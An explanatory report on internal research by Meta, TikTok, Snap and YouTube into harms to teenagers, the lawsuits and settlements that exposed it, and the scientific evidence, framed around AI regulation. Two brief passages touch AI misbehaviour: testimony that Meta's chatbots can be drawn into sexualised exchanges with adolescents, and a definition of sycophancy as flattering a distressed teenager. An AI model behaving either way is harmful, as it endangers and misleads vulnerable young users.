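# Hidden evidence of harm to children on technology platforms, and what it means for regulating AI

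## The companies, the evidence and the legal terms

Several technology companies have found signs of harm when studying the children and teenagers who use their products, but the public learned of the findings years later, from a leak or a lawsuit. In August 2022, for example, staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in an internal presentation that 18.3% of the teenagers active on Instagram over one week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. The figure appeared four years later in a ruling against the company, the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

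The first large disclosure came in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (as Meta was then called), had copied before she left. Since 2022, young people, their families and school districts have filed thousands of lawsuits in California state courts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta, Google and others lawsuits (re minors' social media addiction, USA)*. State attorneys general have also sued, and in March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. The companies have for years disputed that they harm children through deliberate design choices, as the Associated Press's *Big Tech's tobacco or opioid moment* (2026) recounts.

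Most of the California lawsuits name four companies, which are Meta, Google (for YouTube), ByteDance (for TikTok) and Snap (for Snapchat). American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's platforms. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, which the New Mexico judge cited, 73% of US teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The record is fullest for Meta because a leak and several trials have made its files public, but this is not evidence that the other companies knew less. The record has also begun to include evidence about chatbots. An expert on child exploitation told the New Mexico court how adults and adolescents can draw Meta's chatbots into sexualised exchanges.

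### How a platform earns money, and what it can measure

Facebook and Instagram are free for most users and make money by selling advertising. Advertising brought in $58.14 billion of Meta's $59.89 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2025, or about 97%, according to *Meta's US$200 Billion Year Signals AI Ad Strength*, by the trade-press writer The Malketeer. Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by their average price. The number of ads shown rose 18% over the year and the average price rose 6%, which implies that advertising revenue grew about 25%. Roughly three quarters of that growth came from showing more ads.

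A platform can show more ads by attracting more users, showing them ads more often, or keeping them on the app for longer. The time users spend therefore has a fairly direct monetary value. Companies track it together with clicks, likes, comments and shares as "engagement". In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) lists its ability to retain or increase engagement among the factors its business depends on. An extra hour on Instagram is not harmful just because it makes money for Meta. The judge who ruled against Meta also found that its platforms give many people something of value, such as contact with friends or, for small businesses, customers.

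The main tool for holding attention is the recommendation feed, a stream of posts that software picks for each user. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms in the New Mexico case, described it as a system that selects and ranks items according to goals its developers set. In outline, the software gathers posts it could show, estimates how likely the user is to watch, like or comment on each one, combines those estimates into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts first. It then uses what the user does next as data for the following round. Late in 2025, changes to this kind of ranking, along with other changes, raised time spent on Threads, Meta's text-based app, by 20%, according to PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains*.

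Meta chooses what its feed optimises for. Narayanan testified that the company could have the same system optimise for education or well-being, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over a longer period. Other features work alongside the feed. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, infinite scroll keeps loading posts so the page never ends, and push notifications prompt users to return. A graphic in a May 2020 Meta presentation had arrows running from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent.

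A company that runs such a system can study its users in unusual detail. It logs what each account does and when, so it can count the teenagers who are scrolling late at night. It can survey users and match their answers to their activity. It can also run experiments, changing a feature for a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else, which is the most reliable way to learn whether the feature changes behaviour or mood.

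Outsiders can do little of this. Pew can ask teenagers how often they open an app, but it cannot see what the app showed them, and an academic cannot switch off notifications for a random tenth of Instagram users. Even simple user counts come from the companies' own data. An expert witness for the state told the New Mexico court that 195,453 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram monthly as of March 2024, a figure he took from Meta's internal data. Meta says in a securities filing that it calculates its key user numbers from its own data on account activity.

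Meta regularly publishes reports on how common violations of its content rules are. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, testified that these reports measure how well Meta detects problems, and that a teenager could not learn from them how many users encounter sexual exploitation or material on suicide. The judge agreed that the reports do not adequately disclose the risks.

Internal evidence also has limits. The 18.3% figure is the share of teenagers who showed certain behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether Instagram caused that behaviour. An experiment could help settle that, but Narayanan found that the experiments Meta commonly ran were very short.

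Internal research means studies that a company runs on its own users and normally has no duty to publish. Pre-deployment evidence is what a company knew about the risks of a product or feature before releasing it, such as a child-safety adviser's objection to a feature still in design. Post-deployment evidence is what it learned after release from surveys, experiments, usage logs or complaints, such as the 2022 figures on problematic use. Pre-deployment evidence helps in judging whether the company should have released the feature at all, or in that form, while post-deployment evidence helps in judging whether it should have changed the feature or warned people once it knew.

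Meta's May 2020 presentation "Teen Fundamentals" drew together research on the adolescent brain and nearly 80 of the company's own product studies. It was both post-deployment evidence about Instagram as it then stood and pre-deployment evidence about any feature Meta later built for teenagers.

### Allegation, finding, settlement

Claims about what a company knew vary widely in how well they have been proved. An allegation is a claim that nobody has yet proved. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state's December 2023 complaint alleged that Meta had called its platforms safe for children despite repeated warnings from employees and outside experts. A complaint can quote real documents and still be one-sided, because the party that wrote it chose the quotations.

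A finding is a conclusion that a jury or judge reaches after hearing both sides. In most civil cases, the claim must be more likely true than not, a lower bar than in a criminal trial. An appeal court can also overturn a finding. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman. Both companies said they disagreed with the verdict, and Google's spokesman called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child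 safeguards for Meta* reports that Meta has also said it will appeal the New Mexico ruling.

A settlement ends a case by agreement, usually without any admission of wrongdoing. No judge or jury decides who was right, and each side continues to give its own account. When 51 attorneys general settled with Meta in August 2026, the California Attorney General repeated the allegation that Meta had misled families about the existence and severity of the risks. Meta (2026) described the settlement as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens."

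These differences matter most when a company is said to have "hidden" evidence of harm. The claim means that the company had the evidence, kept it from people who had reason to want it and, usually, told them something more reassuring. An internal document can largely establish the first point by itself. To establish the last, someone has to compare the document with the company's public statements and judge whether those statements were misleading. The New Mexico jury made that judgment. The Associated Press' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026) reports that the jury found violations of state law on the accusation that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. A finding of negligent design does not establish concealment, because a company can be careless without hiding anything. Nor does a large settlement, though its size may indicate how the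 company viewed its chances.

### Legal terms

Most of the internal documents in these cases came out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Courts often let the parties keep such material secret at first. An unsealed filing is a court document that was once fully or partly secret and has since become public.

When thousands of people bring similar claims, courts pick a few for bellwether trials, test cases that show both sides how the rest may go. The Los Angeles verdict came from the first bellwether among the California state cases. The second never reached a jury because Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*) and Snap settled on the next working day (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). A separate group of cases is in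 federal court in Oakland, where the attorneys general settled with Meta in the second week of a bellwether trial involving four states (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

That settlement was a consent judgment, which a judge enters as a court order and can then enforce. It does not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

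State consumer protection laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can enforce them. Internal research is powerful evidence under such a law because a court can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff had found. New Mexico's version is the Unfair Practices Act, and Newsday reported that the jury there agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's inexperience.

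Public nuisance is a claim that someone's conduct harms the community at large, and a court can order that person to remedy the harm, which is called abatement. The New Mexico judge adopted Meta's own analogy of a factory that pollutes the air, in which the platforms are the factory, the content is its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the pollution. IAPP's *A view from DC* distinguishes money paid for abatement, which resembles the cost of an environmental clean-up, from a civil penalty, which punishes past misconduct. New Mexico's nuisance statute, unlike the older judge-made law, also requires that the defendant acted knowingly, so what the company's researchers had told it is relevant there.

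Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. The protection depends on whether the duty at issue comes from the company's role as a publisher. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over product design and the companies' own statements. The New Mexico judge accepted that approach, though he found no binding precedent and relied on rulings from other jurisdictions.

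The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law, requires online services that are aimed at children, or that actually know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal data. The states alleged that Meta routinely collected such data without consent, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

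### Terms from regulation and AI

Lawsuits reveal evidence after the harm has happened. Some newer laws try to reveal it earlier through mandatory disclosure, a legal duty to give specified safety information to a regulator, researchers or the public. Parents may never see a report that goes only to a regulator. These laws often require a risk assessment, a company's documented study of the harms its service may cause and the steps it has taken against them. An independent auditor is an outside examiner who has access to company records and checks whether the company is meeting its obligations. Age assurance means estimating or verifying a user's age, with methods ranging from guessing it from behaviour to checking an identity document.

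A companion chatbot is an AI system built or used for sustained personal or emotional conversation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is misleading or unsafe, for example by agreeing with a distressed teenager's worst conclusions about herself.

### Main events, 2021 to 2026

| Date | Event | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Newspaper begins publishing internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen leaked | Leak | *The Wall Street Journal* |
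| From 2022 | Families and school districts file thousands of suits in California state courts | Allegation | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
| 5 December 2023 | New Mexico sues Meta | Allegation | First Judicial District Court of New Mexico |
| 24 March 2026 | New Mexico jury finds 75,000 violations of consumer protection law; penalty of $375 million | Finding (jury) | First Judicial District Court of New Mexico |
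| 25 March 2026 | Los Angeles jury finds Meta and Google negligent; damages of $6 million | Finding (jury), under appeal by Meta | Michigan Public |
| 6 August 2026 | New Mexico judge rules that Meta contributed to a public nuisance; abatement fund of $567 million | Finding (judge) | First Judicial District Court of New Mexico |
| 26 August 2026 | Meta settles with 51 attorneys general | Settlement | California Attorney General |
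| 30 October and 2 November 2026 | Meta, then Snap, settle the second Los Angeles bellwether case | Settlement | Law360 |

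## What the companies' own research found about children

These studies became public mainly through Haugen, who leaked Instagram's surveys of teenagers in 2021, and through people suing the companies, who later obtained far more in discovery. The fullest collection is in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which six school districts argued that their claims against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google should go to trial. Its account remains an allegation, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the claims "rely on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

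### The leaked Instagram slides

The Wall Street Journal (2021) made public a 2019 Instagram slide that contained the sentence "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The number came from a survey of 22,410 users in six countries about "hard life moments" such as loneliness, family stress and unhappiness with one's body. Meta later published the presentation, with its own comments on every slide, as Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. The comments explain who answered the question.

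The researchers first asked each person six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether they had experienced particular problems in the past 30 days. These questions were about life in general and did not mention Instagram. Anyone who answered yes to at least one could then receive a follow-up survey on one of those problems. The researchers asked only in the follow-up whether Instagram had made the problem better or worse or had no impact. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the follow-up on body image.

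The "one in three" is therefore a share of girls who already had body image problems. Raychoudhury (2021), then Facebook's head of research, made this the company's main objection in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. Raychoudhury reported that 22% of these girls said Instagram made them feel better about the problem and 45.5% said it made no difference. That leaves about 32.5%, or fewer than 50 girls, who said it made things worse. Even if the girls surveyed had been a random sample, which Facebook says they were not, sampling error alone would put the true share between about 25% and 40%. The share of all teenage girls would be smaller. If half of them had body image problems, for example, "one in three" would become one in six.

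The objection is correct, but it applies more to the slide's headline than to the Wall Street Journal, which had described the slide as summarising research about "teen girls who experience the issues". The newspaper also quoted an internal presentation from March 2020 that included this condition: 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

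Raychoudhury also pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, all except body image, girls were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Among those who had felt sad, 57% said it made things better and 9% said worse. For loneliness the figures were 51% and 13%, and for anxiety 40% and 12%. These favourable figures have the same weakness as the unfavourable one, because they also rely on people's own judgement of how Instagram had affected them.

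A second leaked presentation, from October 2019, combined interviews and focus groups with 40 teenagers and a survey of 1,296 teenagers in the United States and 1,309 in Britain. According to one slide, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". Commenting on the presentation, Facebook noted that the finding came from the 40 teenagers in the interviews and focus groups, whom it had recruited because of their negative experiences. The discussion guide also included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

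The survey asked teenagers which of a list of feelings they had had in the past month, and whether any had started on Instagram. Among those who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling began there. Among those who had had suicidal thoughts, 6% in the United States and 13% in Britain said the thoughts began there, according to the slide. Facebook objected that the calculation left out everyone who had had such feelings but traced none of them to Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 16 (1%, by the company's rounding) said they had had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. The company added that the sample covered only accounts with a current email address and was not representative. One of the researchers testified that it was representative "to the best of our ability", according to the districts' brief.

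Another internal study found that Instagram showed vulnerable teenagers more material that researchers called "eating disorder adjacent", as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. An earlier internal project tried to identify posts likely to make people compare their looks unfavourably with others'. For one teenager in ten, such posts made up 57% of the recommendations in Explore, Instagram's page for discovering new accounts, according to the districts. A feed that learns from behaviour could produce this result without anyone intending it, because a girl who lingers on such posts is shown more of them.

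### Time and control

The 18.3% figure for problematic use in August 2022 came from one of many attempts by Meta to measure whether teenagers could control their use. In 2023 its researchers divided the problem into low "attentiveness", which meant using the app habitually or without intending to, and low "capability", which meant feeling unable to limit use even when wanting to. The districts' brief contains these and other results.

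| Date | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 2019 | 1,000 teenagers | 23% said they wasted too much time on Instagram; 19% said they often or very often missed out on life because of it |
| 2023 | 4,000 US teenagers, in a study designed to follow them through a school year | Early results: 37% had low attentiveness and 28% had trouble with capability |
| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries | Nearly 40% had low attentiveness and 20% low capability on Instagram |
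| 2023 | Teenage Instagram users | 56% found it hard to manage their time on social media; 14% said Instagram made this worse |

The results in the last row depend heavily on the wording. Four times as many teenagers reported difficulty managing their time on social media as said Instagram made that difficulty worse. The school-year study found little connection between attentiveness and family income, parents' marital status or parental supervision, which counts against the idea that the problem lies mainly at home.

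Activity logs don't depend on people describing their own habits accurately. Of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week, 43.3% opened it at least once between midnight and 4 a.m., and 4.6% did so every night. According to the districts, two thirds of teenagers with problematic late-night use started a session from a notification.

In the case brought by state attorneys general, Meta argued that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis and that the science is uncertain. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not accept this as a reason to avoid a trial. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites the 56% figure and a 2019 Instagram study that reported that "addiction is common on IG". She held that a jury could reasonably find Meta's denials untrue, but did not decide whether they were.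 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had agreed under oath that the company knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

### Unwanted contact

In 2021, Instagram surveyed users about bad experiences during the previous seven days. Among those under 16, 13% reported unwanted sexual advances, 26% had seen hostility towards someone because of race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after viewing others' posts. According to the districts, the sexual advances came overwhelmingly from strangers. The survey figures appeared in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), an article about Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at the company.

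The first figures had been higher, and the company revised them down after a reassessment. Stone answered that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define an unwanted advance. A worldwide average may differ from any one country's figure, and respondents may have counted different things. The loose definition was less of a flaw, though, because the survey measured what users had experienced, which can include messages that frighten a 14-year-old without breaking any of the rules that Meta's public reports track.

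Meta had used this approach before, when it surveyed 30,000 Instagram users in May 2019 and again in October. Teenagers reported significantly more negative experiences than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas.

The company's records also showed that Instagram's feature for suggesting accounts to follow could connect adults with children. In 2022, an internal audit found that in a single day the feature had recommended to teenagers 1.4 million accounts that Meta suspected of inappropriate contact with children. According to an internal document from 2023, nearly 2 million minors were recommended to "groomers" over three months, and 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request. Both figures come from the districts' brief. Stone disputed the brief's allegations generally and said that Meta's safety measures for teenagers are effective.

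### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta's researchers and the measurement company Nielsen designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to study how Meta's apps affected users' well-being, among other things. They planned to ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who kept using the apps as usual. They would combine surveys with data from the apps and from participants' phones.

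The known result comes from pilot tests that Meta's researchers presented internally in September 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts' brief does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and it does not identify the participants as teenagers. Some news reports, including KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, described the project as evidence about both Facebook and Instagram, but the quoted result is about Facebook alone. The result is therefore evidence about what Meta knew of its products in general, and only indirect evidence about children on Instagram.

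Meta stopped the project and did not publish the result. Stone said that the method was flawed. Internally, staff had argued that negative news coverage of the company had biased the participants. This concern is reasonable, because participants knew they had given up Facebook, and those who had read that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better. It is harder to say how much of the result these expectations could explain. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked whether they could explain all of it, and a member of staff wrote that the study did "show causal impact on social comparison". In December 2020, a Meta data scientist also cited an experiment in which a month away from Facebook improved people's self-reported well-being. That makes it less likely that the result was due to chance, although expectations may have influenced that experiment too.

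### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

TikTok's documents are largely about habit. In one, the company identified a "habit moment" after about 260 short videos in the first week, or about 37 a day. The districts describe this moment as the point at which use becomes automatic. The threshold may partly reflect who liked the app from the start, since keen users watch more and tend to stay. In 2021, TikTok's safety staff wrote that compulsive use was "rampant" and correlated with anxiety and with poorer memory and analytical skills.

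TikTok's tools for limiting use did little to change this. Before TikTok launched optional tools for tracking time and setting breaks, it predicted from tests that they would not reduce teenagers' use. By late 2022, as politicians' criticism grew, the safety team had proposed a hard cap for teenagers, while the government relations team favoured a limit teenagers could turn off. In 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute default limit, which a teenager could pass by entering a four-digit code.

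In tests of its screen-time tools, TikTok found no "negative impact" on the length of minors' sessions or on the number of daily users, a poor result for tools meant to reduce use. It was consistent with an internal product document that read "Our goal is not to reduce time spent". The public version of the brief blacks out many of the figures, including how large a fall in use TikTok's managers would accept. TikTok's owner has set stricter limits on Douyin, the Chinese version of the app, where verified users under 14 have had a 40-minute daily cap since 2021 and cannot use the app between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

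Most of the evidence about Snap concerns research the company did not do. Morgan Hammerstrom, Snap's head of user research, had conducted or overseen thousands of projects, but she testified that she had never studied whether users found Snapchat addictive or how it affected young people's mental health. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive, said under oath that he had never commissioned research into whether Snapchat was endangering young people.

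Snap still had some warning signs. Its "Streaks" feature counts the consecutive days on which two friends have messaged each other, and 41% of high school users kept an average of 9.5 Streaks going at once. According to an internal document, users "feel obligated" to maintain them, and this becomes stressful. In 2023, educators and school police officers told Snap's head of platform safety that parents and students regularly reported harms connected to the app. The districts call Snap's lack of research deliberate, but the testimony establishes only that Snap did not do the research. It is therefore difficult to accuse Snap of hiding a study, but the company also had little basis for telling parents that its features were safe for teenagers' mental health.

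YouTube launched autoplay in 2015 with the setting on for users of every age, and soon credited it with 16% of viewing time on desktop computers. According to a later internal document, autoplay caused well-being problems for some users, and according to another, its share of viewing time doubled at night. In 2021 YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17.

That year YouTube also asked outside experts about the risks of its recommendations to teenagers. The experts were concerned about repetition, because a video about an ideal body may be harmless by itself but harmful as one of many. The company estimated that someone watching a video that strongly encouraged social comparison had a 45% chance of getting two similar recommendations next. The experts considered three or more such videos in one session too many.

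YouTube responded with a system, presented internally in August 2022 as Project VIBE, that identified such videos and spread them out. It did not extend the system to Shorts, its feed of brief videos, until late 2023, and the system worked only for logged-in users who had given a teenager's age, about 3% of daily users. YouTube's former head of mental health, Jessica DiVento Dzuban, wrote that withholding the system from some teenagers as a test would probably be unethical if the company believed this increased their risk. She was describing a hypothesis that the company had not tested, though the districts treat her statement almost as an admission of harm.

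TikTok, Google and Snap did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the brief, according to Insurance Journal. In court, all four companies argued that the districts had not separated the effects of the platforms' design from those of other causes.

### Evidence Meta had before it decided

Most of this research measured products already in use. In three cases, Meta's leaders also had advice or test results when they made a specific decision about a feature.

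In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned Instagram filters that reshape a user's face as cosmetic surgery would, and consulted outside experts. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General, citing the states' unsealed complaint, puts the number of experts at 21, while an internal document quoted by the districts refers to 18. A large majority recommended a ban, and the experts warned that children and people with a history of eating disorders were particularly vulnerable. Instagram's head of public policy told Zuckerberg that the experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm here."

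According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting on the subject, vetoed the ban and called the concerns "paternalistic". In May 2020, Meta allowed people to create and share the filters again but kept them out of the gallery where it promotes effects. An internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" among the main considerations. The vice president of product design wrote to Zuckerberg that she would support his decision but did not think it was "the right call given the risks".

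The experts relied on their knowledge of body image and had not run a trial of the filters on teenagers. Meta did have some evidence of its own from a survey of 100,000 people, which found that sharing or viewing filtered selfies in Instagram Stories made people feel worse. Meta's public response to this episode is its general one, that the districts quote selectively.

In the second case, Meta had run its own tests of Project Daisy, which hid the number of "likes" on other people's posts. It led to a statistically significant drop in how often teenagers and adults compared their likes with others', but also cut advertising revenue by about 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Zuckerberg saw some appeal in the idea but was "unconvinced" that a full launch would be positive. In 2021 Meta released it as an optional setting, which 0.72% of users turned on, according to the districts' brief. The decision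 not to launch it fully is easier to defend than the one on filters, because a small effect on how people compare likes does not establish a large effect on mental health. Some Meta researchers disagreed with the decision, and one called Daisy a rare change that could improve well-being "for almost everyone".

The third decision was whether to make teenagers' accounts private by default. In interviews in Los Angeles in 2019, almost all participants told Meta that younger and new users should start with private accounts, and the researcher in charge recommended this for all teenagers. The growth team calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made this change. In April 2020, Meta told its well-being researchers that it would not change the default settings. Meta also estimated internally that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions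 a day in direct messages.

Meta's leadership considered the question again in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching the change. Only the growth team objected, forecasting a 2.2% loss of daily teenage users over five years. Meta did not launch it that year, but in March 2021 it introduced a weaker version, in which new users under 16 saw a screen with the private option already selected. The survey in which 13% of young teenagers reported sexual advances came four months later. Meta did not extend private settings to all teenage accounts until the end of 2024.

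The districts multiply 5.4 million by 365 and conclude that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. That conclusion goes further than the estimate supports, because it assumes the daily number stayed the same and every unwanted message came from an adult. Meta employees also disagreed about the benefit. One wrote that the 2021 version had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", the company's measures of abuse and rule-breaking. Stone said the lawsuit misrepresents Meta's work on safety features for teenagers and parents, and called that work "broadly effective".

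## How strong the evidence of harm is

Taken at face value, the companies' internal studies show that a substantial minority of teenagers felt worse because of Instagram or had unwelcome encounters there, and that people who left Facebook for a week felt better. The studies don't show how many teenagers became depressed or developed an eating disorder because of these platforms. Independent researchers have studied that question for years and still disagree, partly because the easiest studies to run can't answer it.

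### What each kind of study can establish

Self-report surveys work well for recording events but badly for identifying causes. A 14-year-old knows whether a stranger sent her a sexual message last week, but she cannot know how she would feel if she had never joined Instagram. *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), by Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch of New York University, cites Pew surveys in which 25% of teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health and 50% said it hurt their sleep. In the same surveys, 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives.

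Correlational studies compare heavy users of social media with lighter users. Haidt and Rausch describe a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. The link sounds much less worrying when other researchers express it as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 in which 0 means no linear relationship. A 2022 review by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, covering 226 studies, put the correlation at 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

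Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose one teenager in six is a heavy user, and 20% of heavy users are depressed compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy users then have double the risk of depression, but the correlation between heavy use and depression is only about 0.12. So some of the argument over whether the link is trivial or alarming is about how to describe similar data.

Neither number establishes that social media causes depression. The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) gives the example of a teenager who turns to social media for distraction after learning that her parents are divorcing, and who shows the psychological effects of the divorce many months later. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* (2026), based on a survey of pupils in the English city of Bradford, estimates that if the link is causal, a three-hour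 daily limit could prevent up to 13 cases of clinically significant anxiety and depression per school.

Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time and can show which change came first. The psychologist Candice Odgers, a prominent sceptic, wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that when such studies find a link, it is because young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this, and they point to others in which heavier use came first. A five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents suggests that compulsive use and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*). The researchers found no such cycle for anxiety.

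Meta tracked "problematic use", which is closer to compulsive use than to hours on the app. Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, report only a weak link between time spent and anxiety or depression, so how teenagers use the platforms may matter more than how long they use them. The divorce example is a problem even for a longitudinal study, because in that example the social media use does come first.

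### The largest experiment

An experiment deals with that problem by randomly assigning people to leave a platform or stay on it. With enough participants, both groups will have about the same share of people with divorcing parents, so any later difference between them is probably due to leaving.

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) reported the largest experiment of this kind, which they ran with Meta before the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Before and afterwards, participants rated how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or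 anxious, on a scale from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). The researchers combined the three answers into an index.

Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread around the average.) The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain. It would have passed the usual test for statistical significance on its own, but the team examined 61 outcomes, mostly political, and after correcting for that number, the result missed the threshold they had set in advance.

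If 100 Facebook users were lined up from the least to the most content, an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations from leaving Facebook would move a person in the middle up about two places. Happiness rose by 0.053 points on the scale from 0 to 4, the same as if about five in 100 people had answered "often" instead of "sometimes" and the rest had not changed their answers. For Instagram, it would be about four people. Psychological programmes such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had roughly a fifth of their effect.

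A small average effect can hide larger effects on some people. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for men of that age or for older people of either sex. The researchers had not planned this comparison, which makes it weaker evidence, but these women are the participants most like the girls in Instagram's own surveys.

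As in Meta's Project Mercury, participants knew they had left the platform, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Allcott and colleagues reduced this risk by having the control group leave for a week too, but could not rule it out. People who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, so the experiment compares Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok and YouTube, not with life offline. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, and none were children.

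Mercury's findings are still harder to dismiss as a product of bad press, because a much larger published experiment found an effect in the same direction. Meta began deactivating accounts for that experiment in September 2020, the same month its researchers presented the Mercury pilots internally. Under the published study's terms, the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block any result, whereas it was free to keep Mercury's results private.

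### Smaller trials, and teenagers

Reviews that pool smaller trials tend to find larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined 10 trials with 1,491 participants and found that cutting back reduced symptoms of depression by about 0.25 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.41. Haidt and Rausch rely on a review of 32 trials that found effects of 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety.

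The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of 0.088, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he mixed longer breaks with breaks of a day or two, which can leave people irritable and craving the app. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that interventions of less than a week made people feel worse, while longer ones made them feel better. If that is right, Mercury's one-week pilots were close to the minimum length for detecting a benefit. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, still maintains that researchers have reached no consensus that social media is harmful and that the recent jury decisions are not based on good science.

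In the newest experiments on time limits, telling young adults to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health. Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada ran four experiments with more than 870 participants, as Dolan reported in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (2026). Most participants broke the limit. In the first three experiments they began at nearly three hours a day, and those with a 30-minute limit cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. The results are good evidence that asking people to use less achieves little, which TikTok's own tests of its screen-time tools had also shown, but weak evidence about what would happen if people did use much less.

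Most participants in these trials have been adults. The Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial* describes plans for what would be the first trial of social media limits among healthy teenagers. It is due to begin in full in autumn 2026. Some of the 4,000 pupils, aged 12 to 15, would use an app that caps their social media time for six weeks, and the researchers would measure anxiety, sleep and bullying. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, the researchers will assign pupils to the cap in groups, not individually.

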